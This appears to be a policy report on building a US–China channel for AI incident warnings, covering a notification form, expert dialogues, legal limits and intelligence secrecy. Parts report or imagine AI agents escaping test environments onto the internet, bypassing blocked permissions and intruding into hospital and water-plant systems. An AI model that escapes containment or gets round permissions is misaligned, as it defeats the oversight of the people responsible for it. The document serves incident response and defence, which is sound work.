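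Seven fields would probably be enough. In the invented example below, criminals have stolen the weights of an American company's model and are using it to attack hospitals in both countries. The United States sends the first message.

| Field | What the sender writes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the incident began, when someone noticed it and when this message left, all in UTC | Began: unknown. Noticed: 02:10 on 12 January 2027. Sent: 09:30 on 12 January. |
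| Type of system | What the AI system is and who controls it, if known | A language model working as an agent. Criminals are running a stolen copy of a US company's model. The company cannot switch it off. |
| Observed effect | What has happened, without guesses about motive | The agent has locked records at 14 US hospitals. Three are sending ambulances elsewhere. We know of no deaths. A list on one of its servers names nine hospitals in China. |
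| Containment status | What has stopped, what continues and what seems to work | Partly contained. A cloud company has shut down 40 servers, but new ones keep appearing. Switching off one remote-support program blocks the agent's way in. |
| Confidence | How sure the sender is of each main claim | High: the model is stolen. Its files match the company's. Medium: the agent has attacked hospitals in China. Low: who is responsible. |
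| Help requested | Specific actions for the receiver | Check the nine hospitals on the attached list. Ask your cloud companies to copy and then shut down the 12 servers listed. |
| Next update | A fixed time, even if there is no news | 15:30 on 12 January. |

The receiver can act on this without knowing how the model works. At 17:30 in Beijing, the duty officer acknowledges the message and sends the lists to CNCERT. CNCERT calls the nine hospitals and tells them to switch off the remote-support program while their staff keep essential equipment running. Six have already found locked records, but the other three can now switch off the program before the agent reaches them.

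Chinese cloud companies copy the contents of the 12 servers before shutting them down, because switching off a server first may destroy the evidence of where the agent went next. One copy shows that the agent entered a hospital in Chengdu at 23:40 UTC on 11 January, two and a half hours before anyone noticed it in the United States. The Chinese side sends back this finding with the addresses of five more servers, and American investigators look for earlier victims.

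The details in the form prevent some mistakes. At 02:10 UTC, it was still the evening of 11 January in Washington but mid-morning on 12 January in Beijing, so a message that referred to "last night" could send investigators to the wrong logs. Separate confidence ratings keep readers from treating a guess about the culprits as if it were as firm as the finding about the stolen files. The promised update gives Chinese officials less reason to read six hours of silence as a bad sign.

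The first message deliberately leaves out the cause. Reports under the European code include a root cause analysis, a chain of events and details of any corrective action. These make sense in a report that companies may submit days later and then update every four weeks. The short bilateral plan includes a request for a model card, a document describing what a model can do and how its developer tested it. A model card wouldn't help a hospital keep its pharmacy open, and requesting one might delay the message while the company's lawyers read it.

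### False alarms, silence and deception

Some warnings will be wrong, for example because an engineer misread a log or mistook a human hacker for an AI agent. Neither government should punish the other for an honest mistake, since the sender would then wait until it was certain before sending another warning. But the sender should correct the mistake quickly. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false missile alert to people's phones during a drill, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones, partly because nobody had prepared one. The two governments should write their cancellation message in advance and mark every practice message as an exercise at the beginning and end.

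Silence is harder to interpret. If Beijing sends nothing for six months, there may have been no incident, or nobody may have noticed one, or officials may have decided not to report it. A monthly message would at least show that the line works and is staffed. In it, the sender could also state that it has no incident to report, although that wouldn't prove much, since the developer may not have discovered an incident yet, as in the Australian case.

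Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), thinks a notification mechanism is easily within reach but doubts whether the two countries would use it effectively. His worry seems right, because using the mechanism means admitting a problem to a rival, whereas setting it up takes little effort and lets each government claim credit on the day it opens.

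A government could also send a false warning to make the other disconnect important systems, or to learn from the reply how much the other can detect. It might ask for help as a pretext for learning how hospital networks are set up. A third party could forge a message. The receiver can protect itself by calling back through a number it already has, checking the claims on its own systems, and starting with steps it can easily reverse. In the invented case, a hospital can switch off the remote-support program in a minute and switch it on again later. A request to disconnect every hospital in a province should require much stronger evidence.

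The country receiving a report can check some claims more easily than others. China could confirm that the nine hospitals exist, that six had locked records and that the agent was running on the listed servers. It couldn't confirm that criminals had stolen the model, because the American company would hold most of the evidence. It also couldn't easily rule out that an American agency had used the model and described the attack as a crime.

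China can check the claims it needs to protect its hospitals. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism would not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. That is mostly right for containing an incident, but too optimistic about calming a government that suspects an attack, because that government can't verify the statement that matters most to it, "this was not us". A long record of accurate warnings would make such a statement more believable, especially if some of them had embarrassed the sender. Sharing American victims' evidence would also help, though a determined sceptic could say that someone had staged it.

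Outside investigators may be able to fill part of the gap after the emergency. OpenAI and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published detailed reports on the Hugging Face breach, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). A foreign government has more reason to believe an account that people outside the company have examined. But those reports came out weeks after the incident. Both groups are also American, so Chinese officials might still want a Chinese expert to question the investigators.

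### What the experts could prepare

Only governments can send an official warning, since only they can speak for the country, name the office that will answer and order an agency to act. If a professor at a track 1.5 meeting learned of an attack and emailed a Chinese colleague, the message might help, but the Chinese government couldn't know whether the US government stood behind it. The colleague would also have no authority to shut down a server. Experts should therefore stay out of the official warning channel during an incident unless their government asks for their help.

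They could do much of the work beforehand. The form is a good first task, and unofficial groups have completed longer documents. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes a white paper on testing military AI that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts finished after nearly two years of discussion. A one-page form for two countries should take much less time, particularly if the participants test an early version rather than argue over every word.

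The two sides would need to discuss how to translate some terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a reader could mistake a message about an AI safety incident for a report of a cyberattack. "Contained" might be translated as "under control", which sounds much more reassuring. If a translator rendered "confidence" as *xinxin*, a Chinese reader might think the sender was expressing optimism instead of estimating how likely a claim was to be true.

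Even the name of the channel is unsettled. The American text refers to a communication channel for incidents, but 凤凰网 called the arrangement Bessent described a *fengxian tongbao qudao*, or "risk notification channel". A risk can exist before any incident occurs, so a Chinese reader could expect earlier and more frequent warnings. *Tongbao* can also mean a notice that an authority circulates to criticise someone. A track 1.5 group could agree on paired English and Chinese phrases for every field, so that duty officers can choose from a list and write as little as possible themselves.

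The group could then run drills with the form. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, covers a tabletop exercise that included incident response and crisis management for military AI. A drill for the channel could be much simpler. An American participant would fill in the form from a page of messy notes, a translator would put it into Chinese, and a Chinese participant would write down what they would do next. Comparing that answer with what the sender wanted would show which fields had failed. The organisers should sometimes include a false claim or leave out a time, to see whether anyone asks about it.

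Participants could use past cases to test whether the form works with the information people actually have at the time. For the Hugging Face breach, they could fill it in first as of OpenAI's internal security alert on 27 June 2026, and again as of its public disclosure on 21 July. The June version would contain little more than a time and a vague description, with low confidence in everything else. Most officials probably wouldn't have sent it to a rival government. Participants could discuss what one further fact would have persuaded those officials to send it, and whether anybody at the company could have found it that day.

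## What universities and companies would contribute, and what restrains them

The main reason to have companies in the talks is their access to logs. Only someone with access to OpenAI's logs, for example, could say what its staff might have found on 27 June. A victim may notice the damage first, but the developer can usually see what the model did before anyone else can. Huxiu reports that about 1,200 OpenAI test agents took part in the July events, that they set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them got out of their test environment and onto the internet. Hugging Face could find traces of the break-in on its own servers, but OpenAI presumably held the record of how the agents had organised themselves.

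University researchers can check part of a company's account of an incident by making a similar model fail in a similar way. Companies cite trade secrets when they refuse to open their core code, as Huxiu's commentator points out, so outsiders mostly have to rely on a company's own account of how serious its incident was. Researchers can also publish their method, so that people in both countries can try it.

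Universities and companies have had only a small part in the talks so far. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, found that most participants in recent track 2 talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals. They gave no count, but Sun works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks with Brookings and is in a position to know. The mix may have improved a little since. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, reports that the 40 or so people at the August 2026 meeting included university experts and American business figures, among them John Thornton, a former president of Goldman Sachs. A banker could advise on how markets might react to an incident, but the group would need people with technical knowledge to explain why an AI agent ignored an instruction.

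### Work for each group

| Task | Who would lead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incident taxonomy | Academics | A list of types of failure in English and Chinese, with an example of each |
| Reproducible test cases | University and institute laboratories | A package that either side can run on an open model |
| Case reviews | The company that had the incident | A timeline of what its staff knew and when |
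| Technical contact list | Developers and cloud companies | Job titles and phone numbers that someone answers at night |

Academics from both countries could develop a shared taxonomy, or classification, of the ways AI systems fail, beginning with failures of reliability and leaving privacy for later. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk it tracked except privacy. The documents were collected in April 2024, and American policy has changed a good deal since, but engineers in both countries still want reliable systems.

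A reproducible test case lets one laboratory cause the same failure that another has seen. Suppose researchers want to study agents that get around a blocked permission. They choose a model with public weights, so both sides have identical copies, and record the version, the instructions, the agent's tools and what counts as a failure. They then build a mock network that has no internet connection and contains a locked folder of fake invoices. Because a model can behave differently from one run to the next, each side runs the test 100 times.

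If the agent opens the folder 12 times in Beijing and 15 times in California, the difference could easily be chance. If the results are 12 and 60, the laboratories have probably set something up differently, and they might learn more about the failure by finding that difference than they would from matching results. Using fake invoices also matters, because a test that showed how to break into a real system would help attackers too.

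In a case review, a company would describe what its staff saw, hour by hour, and experts from the other country would ask questions. The Hugging Face breach is an obvious first case because detailed accounts of it are already public. A Chinese company should present the second case, perhaps a failure involving the OpenClaw agent. Otherwise, the reviews would soon consist only of American companies admitting failures to Chinese experts.

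Keeping the contact list is the dullest of the four jobs but might be the most useful. Governments would still send the official warnings, but an engineer at an American developer might then use the list to call a Chinese cloud company and ask whether a certain server was still running. Someone should call every number once a month, since people change jobs.

### The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement

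The obvious American participants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose executive director, Chris Meserole, helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In March 2025 the six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. Their experts and lawyers had worked with the Forum for about a year on what the agreement should cover, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

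The Forum allows members to share three kinds of information. They can report weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They can also report threats, such as a group trying to break into a model, and dangerous capabilities, such as signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that receives this information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, if testers at Google found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models, they could send it to OpenAI. OpenAI could use it to repair its own model, though presumably not to tell customers that Google's was unsafe.

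The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 Forum members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but outsiders can't easily check this. A commenter in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, noted that the full agreement was not public, so it was unclear how the Forum would enforce it. The commenter also thought company lawyers might be more willing to let staff share research with rival laboratories than publish it. That seems right, and it is a reason to hold case reviews in private too.

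The arrangement leaves out every Chinese developer, as well as xAI, smaller companies such as Hugging Face, and universities. The Forum wants to bring in more frontier developers and is exploring how to share information with governments, but it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

A Chinese company has little chance of joining the Frontier Model Forum soon. A business blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models. Organisers of a track 1.5 dialogue would do better to borrow the design of the Forum's exchange. They could write a one-page list of what participants may share and how others may use it, without requiring the six companies to open their own exchange to anyone.

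### Who could take part from China

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 with an event alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. As of June 2025, it did not seem set up to test models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear. That ambiguity might suit a track 1.5 dialogue, which is only half official, but Americans would find it hard to know how much weight to give anything the association agreed to.

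Its members would have to do the technical work. Three of them have tested models for safety: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry; Shanghai AI Laboratory; and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Some of these tests look for content that the government thinks harms China's image. Others resemble Western tests, such as those that check whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Running the same test case on both sides would be a good way to assess it. CAICT often drafts technical standards, so it would be a natural choice for the taxonomy, and the other two would be natural choices for the test cases.

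Tsinghua University would probably host the dialogue. CnAISDA's listed address and phone number are there, and the university already runs the talks with Brookings. Relying on Tsinghua alone would be a mistake, though, because the same few people appear in most of these efforts. Andrew Yao, for example, is a leading figure in CnAISDA and also takes part in the scientists' dialogues on AI safety. Americans who met only this circle could easily overestimate how many people in China share its worries.

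Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba has the broadest knowledge, since it develops models and runs a large cloud service. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish widely used open models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed the voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and one of its models later helped contain OpenAI's agents. All four would be good participants if they were free to attend and American companies were willing to meet them.

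### Secrets, lawsuits and competition law

A raw log can reveal how a company built its agent, including the hidden instructions and tools, and sometimes the names of customers. An account of a failure can leave most of this out, because other developers mainly want to know what the agent was trying to do, which permissions it had and what stopped it. Each company could write this account at home, have it checked, and bring only the finished text to the dialogue. It should also fix the flaw before describing it, because a competitor could otherwise exploit it.

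Lawsuits are harder to guard against. The Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive advantage. The Chatham House rule doesn't remove the legal risk, because it is a promise among the participants and an American court can still order a company to hand over its notes. A future plaintiff may be able to use an engineer's remark that "we first saw this in May."

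Including officials adds to the risk, because the public can request many government records. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in June, calls for clarity about when an agency might have to disclose sensitive information that a company volunteered. Participants could avoid most of the problem by showing officials documents without handing them over, and by discussing only incidents that the company has already described publicly. But lawyers tend to delay public descriptions, so the talks would often take place months after the incidents.

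Competition law restricts agreements between rivals but has never banned all contact between them. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem. A jailbreak is fairly similar to a cyber threat, but a joint decision by five companies to postpone a risky feature is much closer to what the law forbids. Meserole was still asking for clear guidance in June 2026, more than a year after the Forum's members had signed their agreement. A dialogue should therefore have a competition lawyer present and keep prices, customers and release dates off the agenda. China has its own Anti-Monopoly Law, so the Chinese companies would need similar advice.

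### Export controls and data rules

American export controls cover information as well as goods. Telling a foreign citizen about a controlled technology counts as an export, even if it happens in California. The rules do not apply to published information, and much unpublished information about ordinary software can go to China without a licence. But an American company generally needs a licence to share unpublished technical information with an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List, even if it could share the same information with other Chinese organisations without one. The department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025 and BAAI that March. Two of the most useful Chinese participants are therefore among the hardest to talk to, and organisers should check every name against the current list before sending an invitation.

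An exception has a partial precedent. As Siddiqui and colleagues mention, the Biden administration allowed American companies to deal with Chinese entities when developing technical standards. A private discussion of incidents probably wouldn't qualify under that exception, but the Commerce Department could give written advice or issue a similar one. Without a new exception, company lawyers will be cautious, particularly since the department used export controls against Anthropic in June.

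Chinese companies need to worry about data. Under rules that the CAC issued in March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, meaning data whose misuse could endanger such things as national security or public health. The same applies to personal information about more than a million people, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. Smaller transfers face lighter requirements or none. Chatbot logs are full of personal information, because users type in their illnesses and their debts. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign police force or court without official approval. An FBI agent attending in a private capacity would make a careful Chinese lawyer very uncomfortable. (Separate Chinese rules on state secrets and software flaws restrict companies further.)

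The CAC may already be enforcing the data rules against two likely participants. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, cites a Gizmodo report that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' queries to Anthropic's model, Claude. If so, the two companies face scrutiny from both governments over their use of Claude.

Invented data would avoid most of these rules. A university could write a fake log with the same structure as a real one, and both sides could study it without a licence or a security assessment. The fake log would lack the odd details that often explain a real failure, but that is probably acceptable for the first year of meetings.

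### Travel

Chinese AI experts may also be unable to attend. Since early 2026, leading AI staff at private companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad. In late September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Taiwanese site Newtalk in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026). The requirement is not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether it covered every restricted expert's family. Officials apparently fear that technology and talent will end up in the United States. In April, China stopped Meta from buying Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots.

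New border regulations that took effect on 15 September 2026 go further. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that China can bar citizens who break the rules on technology exports from leaving the country if the violation endangers industrial or technological security. In response to public concern, the CAC said the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail story, describes alarm among foreign businesses and ordinary citizens. Chinese engineers invited to discuss model failures in Honolulu would have to be sure that nothing said there counted as exporting technology, and many would sensibly decline.

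Meeting in China would solve only part of the problem, because American companies have their own reasons not to send senior engineers there. A company can give its engineers clean laptops, but they would still know its confidential information. The same regulations allow China to bar foreigners for one to five years if they give false information in a visa application, so American visitors should describe the purpose of the trip exactly. Video calls would suit work on the taxonomy and the test cases. Case reviews depend more on trust, so organisers could hold them in China, with an American company's policy staff attending in person and its engineers answering written questions from home.

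### The dispute over distillation

Twelve days before the September talks in New York, three American agencies made it much harder to bring the two countries' companies into a dialogue together. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, which means training their models on answers from American ones. The agencies accepted that the technique is legitimate in itself, but objected to the scale, which they put at billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, and to deception. The companies allegedly got around American firms' geographic restrictions by buying access through a grey market of resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

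China's foreign ministry dismissed this as unfounded, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported a fuller answer from the commerce ministry, which called the charges groundless but put more effort into defending distillation than denying it. The ministry's spokesperson called distillation a common practice and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, and in the same statement offered constructive talks on AI.

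The governments agreed on their AI dialogue less than three weeks after the accusation, so the dispute did not stop officials from meeting. Experts interviewed by Lim and Kok still saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management. Companies are in a different position because their participation is optional. By 28 September, none of the six had commented publicly on the dialogue, according to Huxiu. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably object to its engineers explaining their model's behaviour to a company accused of copying it, and lawyers at Moonshot AI might worry that the American participants were collecting evidence. CISA, the natural American counterpart of China's computer emergency team, is one of the three agencies that signed the accusation.

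The agencies' advice that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers could also interfere with joint research. A Chinese academic who ran the same test 100 times on an American model might well look like a distiller, and could not tell whether the answers had been altered. This is another reason to base the test cases on open models.

Leaving out the six companies would be the simplest response, and ByteDance, which the agencies did not name, also makes strong models. But the six publish many of the open models that criminals or careless users are likely to be using when an incident occurs. Meserole argues that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that publishing the copy gives those abilities to anyone. If that is right, distilled models are especially likely to cause incidents, and their makers should be in the talks. The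 Chinese companies would reject the description, but they could still help to stop a runaway copy of one of their own models.

American companies are not united about China. Shortly before an internet conference in Wuzhen in early November, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. But Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). If R1 behaved strangely on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft's engineers would have a practical reason to want a contact at DeepSeek.

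Academics could act as go-betweens at the first meetings. American companies would brief American researchers, Chinese companies would brief Chinese researchers, and the two groups of researchers would meet. The researchers would miss some details, and a company could mislead those from its own country. But no engineer would have to answer accusations in person, and nobody would need to discuss how a company had trained its model. Companies could attend in person later, one case at a time.

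### Whether companies should help to write the rules

Companies that help define an incident may choose a definition that rarely applies to them. The Forum's advice shows how this could happen. It wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents, deadlines that leave time for analysis, a say for the companies that would have to report, and voluntary sharing of most near misses. Each idea is defensible, but together they would let developers keep many embarrassing cases to themselves, possibly including the Australian one.

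The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not argue for specific measures. Its member companies can still lobby for themselves. Chinese companies have less freedom to campaign openly, but they too would want a high threshold, given the penalties they face at home.

Excluding companies would be worse, because diplomats and professors would be writing procedures for systems they can't inspect, and might ask for facts that no log contains. They also wouldn't hear about cases like the Hugging Face alert of 27 June, which became public only because OpenAI chose to describe it. Xu and Sun hoped that technical experts would make the talks less political. The distillation dispute suggests they were optimistic about companies, though they may still be right about academics.

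A reasonable compromise is to let companies supply evidence and comment on drafts, while academics and officials write the thresholds. The organisers should publish the names of the participating companies and of anyone who paid for the meetings. They should also invite organisations that have suffered incidents, such as Hugging Face or a hospital that has lost its records to an attack. A hospital manager would probably want to hear about a near miss, and would be harder than a diplomat to persuade that it was too minor to mention.

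## How protecting intelligence limits what can be shared

An account of an AI failure can reveal a lot to a foreign intelligence service even after a company removes its trade secrets. The time of the first alarm may show who was watching, and a request to check certain servers shows which servers the sender knows about. Governments most want to protect their sources and methods, meaning the people, access and techniques they use to gather intelligence. They also have reasons to hide which software flaws they know about, how capable their models are and where their defences are weak.

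### What an analyst could learn from one report

Suppose an American company's unreleased model escapes from a test and gets into the controllers that run pumps at water plants. Plants in China use the same controllers. The model then rents servers from a cloud company in Shenzhen, and hackers take over one of its copies. An engineer in Washington drafts a warning to Beijing that includes everything the US government knows about the incident.

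| Line in the draft | What an analyst in Beijing could infer | What the sender could write instead |
|---|---|---|
| "At 03:12 UTC we saw the agent log in to a server in Shenzhen." | The Americans can watch that company's network. Few people or devices could have recorded the login, so investigators know where to look. | "The developer's logs list 12 servers that the agent rented." (If they do.) |
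| "Hackers now control one copy. We are certain they work for no government." | The Americans can probably read the group's messages. If the group does work for a Chinese agency, the Americans have missed it. | "Someone other than the developer controls one copy." |
| "The agent got in through a flaw in the controller's login page. No patch exists." | How to break into every such controller. If the description is unusually complete, the Americans may have known of the flaw already. | "Disconnect these controllers from the internet." |
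| "It found the flaw alone in 40 minutes. Our previous model failed the same test." | How good an unreleased American model is at hacking, and how fast the company is improving. | "The agent works quickly and without human help." |
| "Our monitoring missed it for 19 days. Sixty plants can't replace the controller before March." | Which American targets are open, until when, and how long an intruder could stay hidden. | Nothing |
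| "We find the copies by the odd way they name their files." | How to avoid detection next time. | "Search for files with these names." |

The edited warning would still let Beijing protect its water plants. The advice on file names is the hardest part to edit, because the receiver needs it and can work out the method from it. The sender would have to accept revealing the method, but the loss may be small because anyone who studies the agent could notice the same thing.

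Leaving out details can also reveal information. The notification form has a field for when someone noticed the incident, which is risky to fill in precisely if that was an intelligence service rather than a plant manager. If American messages usually gave the exact minute, one that gave only the date could suggest an intelligence source. The sender would do better to round every discovery time to the hour or the day, even though this makes it a little harder for the other side to search its logs.

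Leaving the flaw out of a warning protects less than it used to. If the warning names the controller, a skilled team knows where to look, and AI models now find software flaws quickly. The warning should therefore name the controller only if the equipment's owners can act on the advice at once.

### American secrecy and software flaws

American officials could classify most of the engineer's draft. A 2009 executive order lets them classify information about intelligence sources and methods, or about weaknesses in systems that matter to national security, if its release could damage the country. They may also classify a collection of harmless facts that together reveal something sensitive, which a track 1.5 group could assemble by accident if each member contributed one small detail. The rules apply just as strictly to an official who attends in a private capacity.

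Secrecy still leaves room for warnings. American intelligence agencies have a "duty to warn" people when they learn of a specific plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, and they have warned rivals as well as friends. In early 2024, US officials warned Iran before a bombing in Kerman and Russia before an attack on a concert hall near Moscow. They could pass on the conclusion without explaining how they had reached it. Neither warning prevented the attack. Three days before the one near Moscow, which killed more than 140 people, President Putin had publicly likened such Western warnings to blackmail. A government that gets a warning without evidence can easily decide that it is a trick. (The duty covers deliberate threats, so it might not apply to a malfunctioning AI agent at all.)

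The US government has a separate procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies look for "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An agency can tell the maker about a flaw, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it secret for use in spying and cyberattacks. Officials from intelligence, military and civilian departments decide together. They consider how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful it would be to American spies.

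The American process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws generally favours disclosure, according to *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, a study by the American security company Recorded Future. This is difficult to check because the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees American intelligence (ODNI), gives no figure for the flaws that agencies kept secret. It records 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023, including ten flaws that officials had first considered in earlier years. Congress gets a fuller classified report, and loopholes let agencies withhold some flaws from review altogether, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

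AI is straining this system. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI is about to produce far more of them. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts say the government has overpromised on Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating the response to flaws that AI finds, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

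An AI agent might break into hospital computer systems through a software flaw that the NSA is also using. The US government would then have to choose between giving China a full warning and keeping the flaw secret so that the NSA could continue to use it. The Americans at a Track 1.5 meeting couldn't make that choice, and most of them would never learn about it.

### Chinese secrecy and the 2021 rule

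China's law on state secrets covers economic, scientific and technological matters as well as military and diplomatic ones. A revision that took effect in May 2024 added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data that relate to national security and interests, whether or not they are state secrets. A Chinese engineer who wanted to describe an AI failure at a state bank might not know whether the story was secret, and a cautious one would keep quiet. Chinese participants could speak more freely if an authorised office approved their written case studies before each meeting, but those studies would be unlikely to reveal anything unexpected.

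The rule on software flaws is much more precise. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the duty covers products they use as well as products they make, and the deadline means the ministry usually hears about a flaw before a patch exists.

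The rule also limits what Chinese experts may tell foreigners. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that a Chinese researcher may give details of a flaw to the product's maker, even abroad, but not to other foreign organisations or people. China's foreign ministry made the same point to Bloomberg reporters in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), and said the rules are meant to prevent leaks. Recorded Future's description of the rule as a ban on disclosure to foreign entities is therefore slightly too broad. An Alibaba engineer could tell Microsoft about a new flaw in Windows, but could not describe it to an American professor at a track 1.5 meeting.

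In late November 2021, an Alibaba researcher found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, and privately told the foundation that maintains it, as security researchers elsewhere would normally do. A month later, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly, according to the Atlantic Council.

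This makes unpatched flaws a dangerous subject for a meeting. If an American engineer mentioned one in a product that a Chinese company uses, the company's engineer might have to report it to the ministry within two days, even if the meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule. It is less clear whether the reporting requirement covers weaknesses specific to AI, such as jailbreaks. Company lawyers would have to decide, and would probably tell their engineers to avoid discussing those too.

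### Do the reports reach Chinese intelligence?

Reports made under the 2021 rule can reach Chinese intelligence by a route that Cary and Del Rosso pieced together from regulations and membership lists. The ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT, which runs its own database. The partner organisations with access to that database include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a known contractor to the Chinese armed forces.

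It is harder to show what the spies do with this access. The best evidence of misuse is older than the rule and concerns another database, which the Ministry of State Security runs. In 2017 Recorded Future studied 300 flaws and found several dangerous ones that the ministry had probably been slow to publish. Chinese hackers were exploiting one of these, in Microsoft Office, during a 57-day delay. The researchers picked the 300 for their unusual delays or their links to Chinese hackers, so the study can't show how common the practice was. But the database's managers then changed old publication dates to hide the delays, according to The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities*. Those changes suggest that the researchers were right.

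Evidence from after 2021 is more ambiguous. Microsoft saw Chinese hackers use more zero-days in the rule's first year and thought the rule was a likely reason. Recorded Future then counted a drop from 12 in 2023 to 5 in 2024, and suggested that China might be saving its best flaws for a crisis. If the same theory can explain both the rise and the fall, neither is strong evidence for it. Recorded Future also acknowledges that the fall may reflect what outsiders could see rather than a change in activity.

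The drop in published flaws in industrial control systems, such as the water-plant controllers, is clearer evidence of secrecy. CNCERT published a few hundred such flaws a year in its database from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If the industry ministry had been telling the makers about new flaws, patches and publication should have followed. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but heard nothing from it about flaws that others had found in the company's products.

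Leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, mention a request that the police ministry share zero-days from a Chinese hacking contest. China rejects the American charges against i-Soon's employees.

Chinese intelligence clearly has access to many of these reports and probably uses some of them for attacks, but none of this research traces a particular flaw from a company's report under the 2021 rule to a later attack. The rule can also help defenders, because security companies with access to the reports could block attacks before a patch was ready. Greg Austin, who has advised governments on Chinese cyber policy, told Bloomberg that the CIA and NSA also keep flaws secret, and in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the NSA. The main difference is that American companies don't have to give the government the flaws they find.

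Warnings about a runaway AI agent would also have to go to CNCERT. CAICT, which would be a good candidate to work on the shared taxonomy, helps to oversee the industry ministry's platform for reporting software flaws. Washington has to work with these organisations if it wants anyone to act on its warnings, so it should assume that whatever it tells them will reach the Ministry of State Security. Chinese officials will presumably make the same assumption about US intelligence when dealing with CISA and the NSA, which both signed the distillation accusation.

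### The 2024 analysis of safe topics

The most careful attempt to sort subjects by risk is *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It covers what Americans and Chinese could discuss about advanced AI without leaking sensitive information. Guest and Williams wrote about talks without officials, but expected many of their points to apply to track 1.5.

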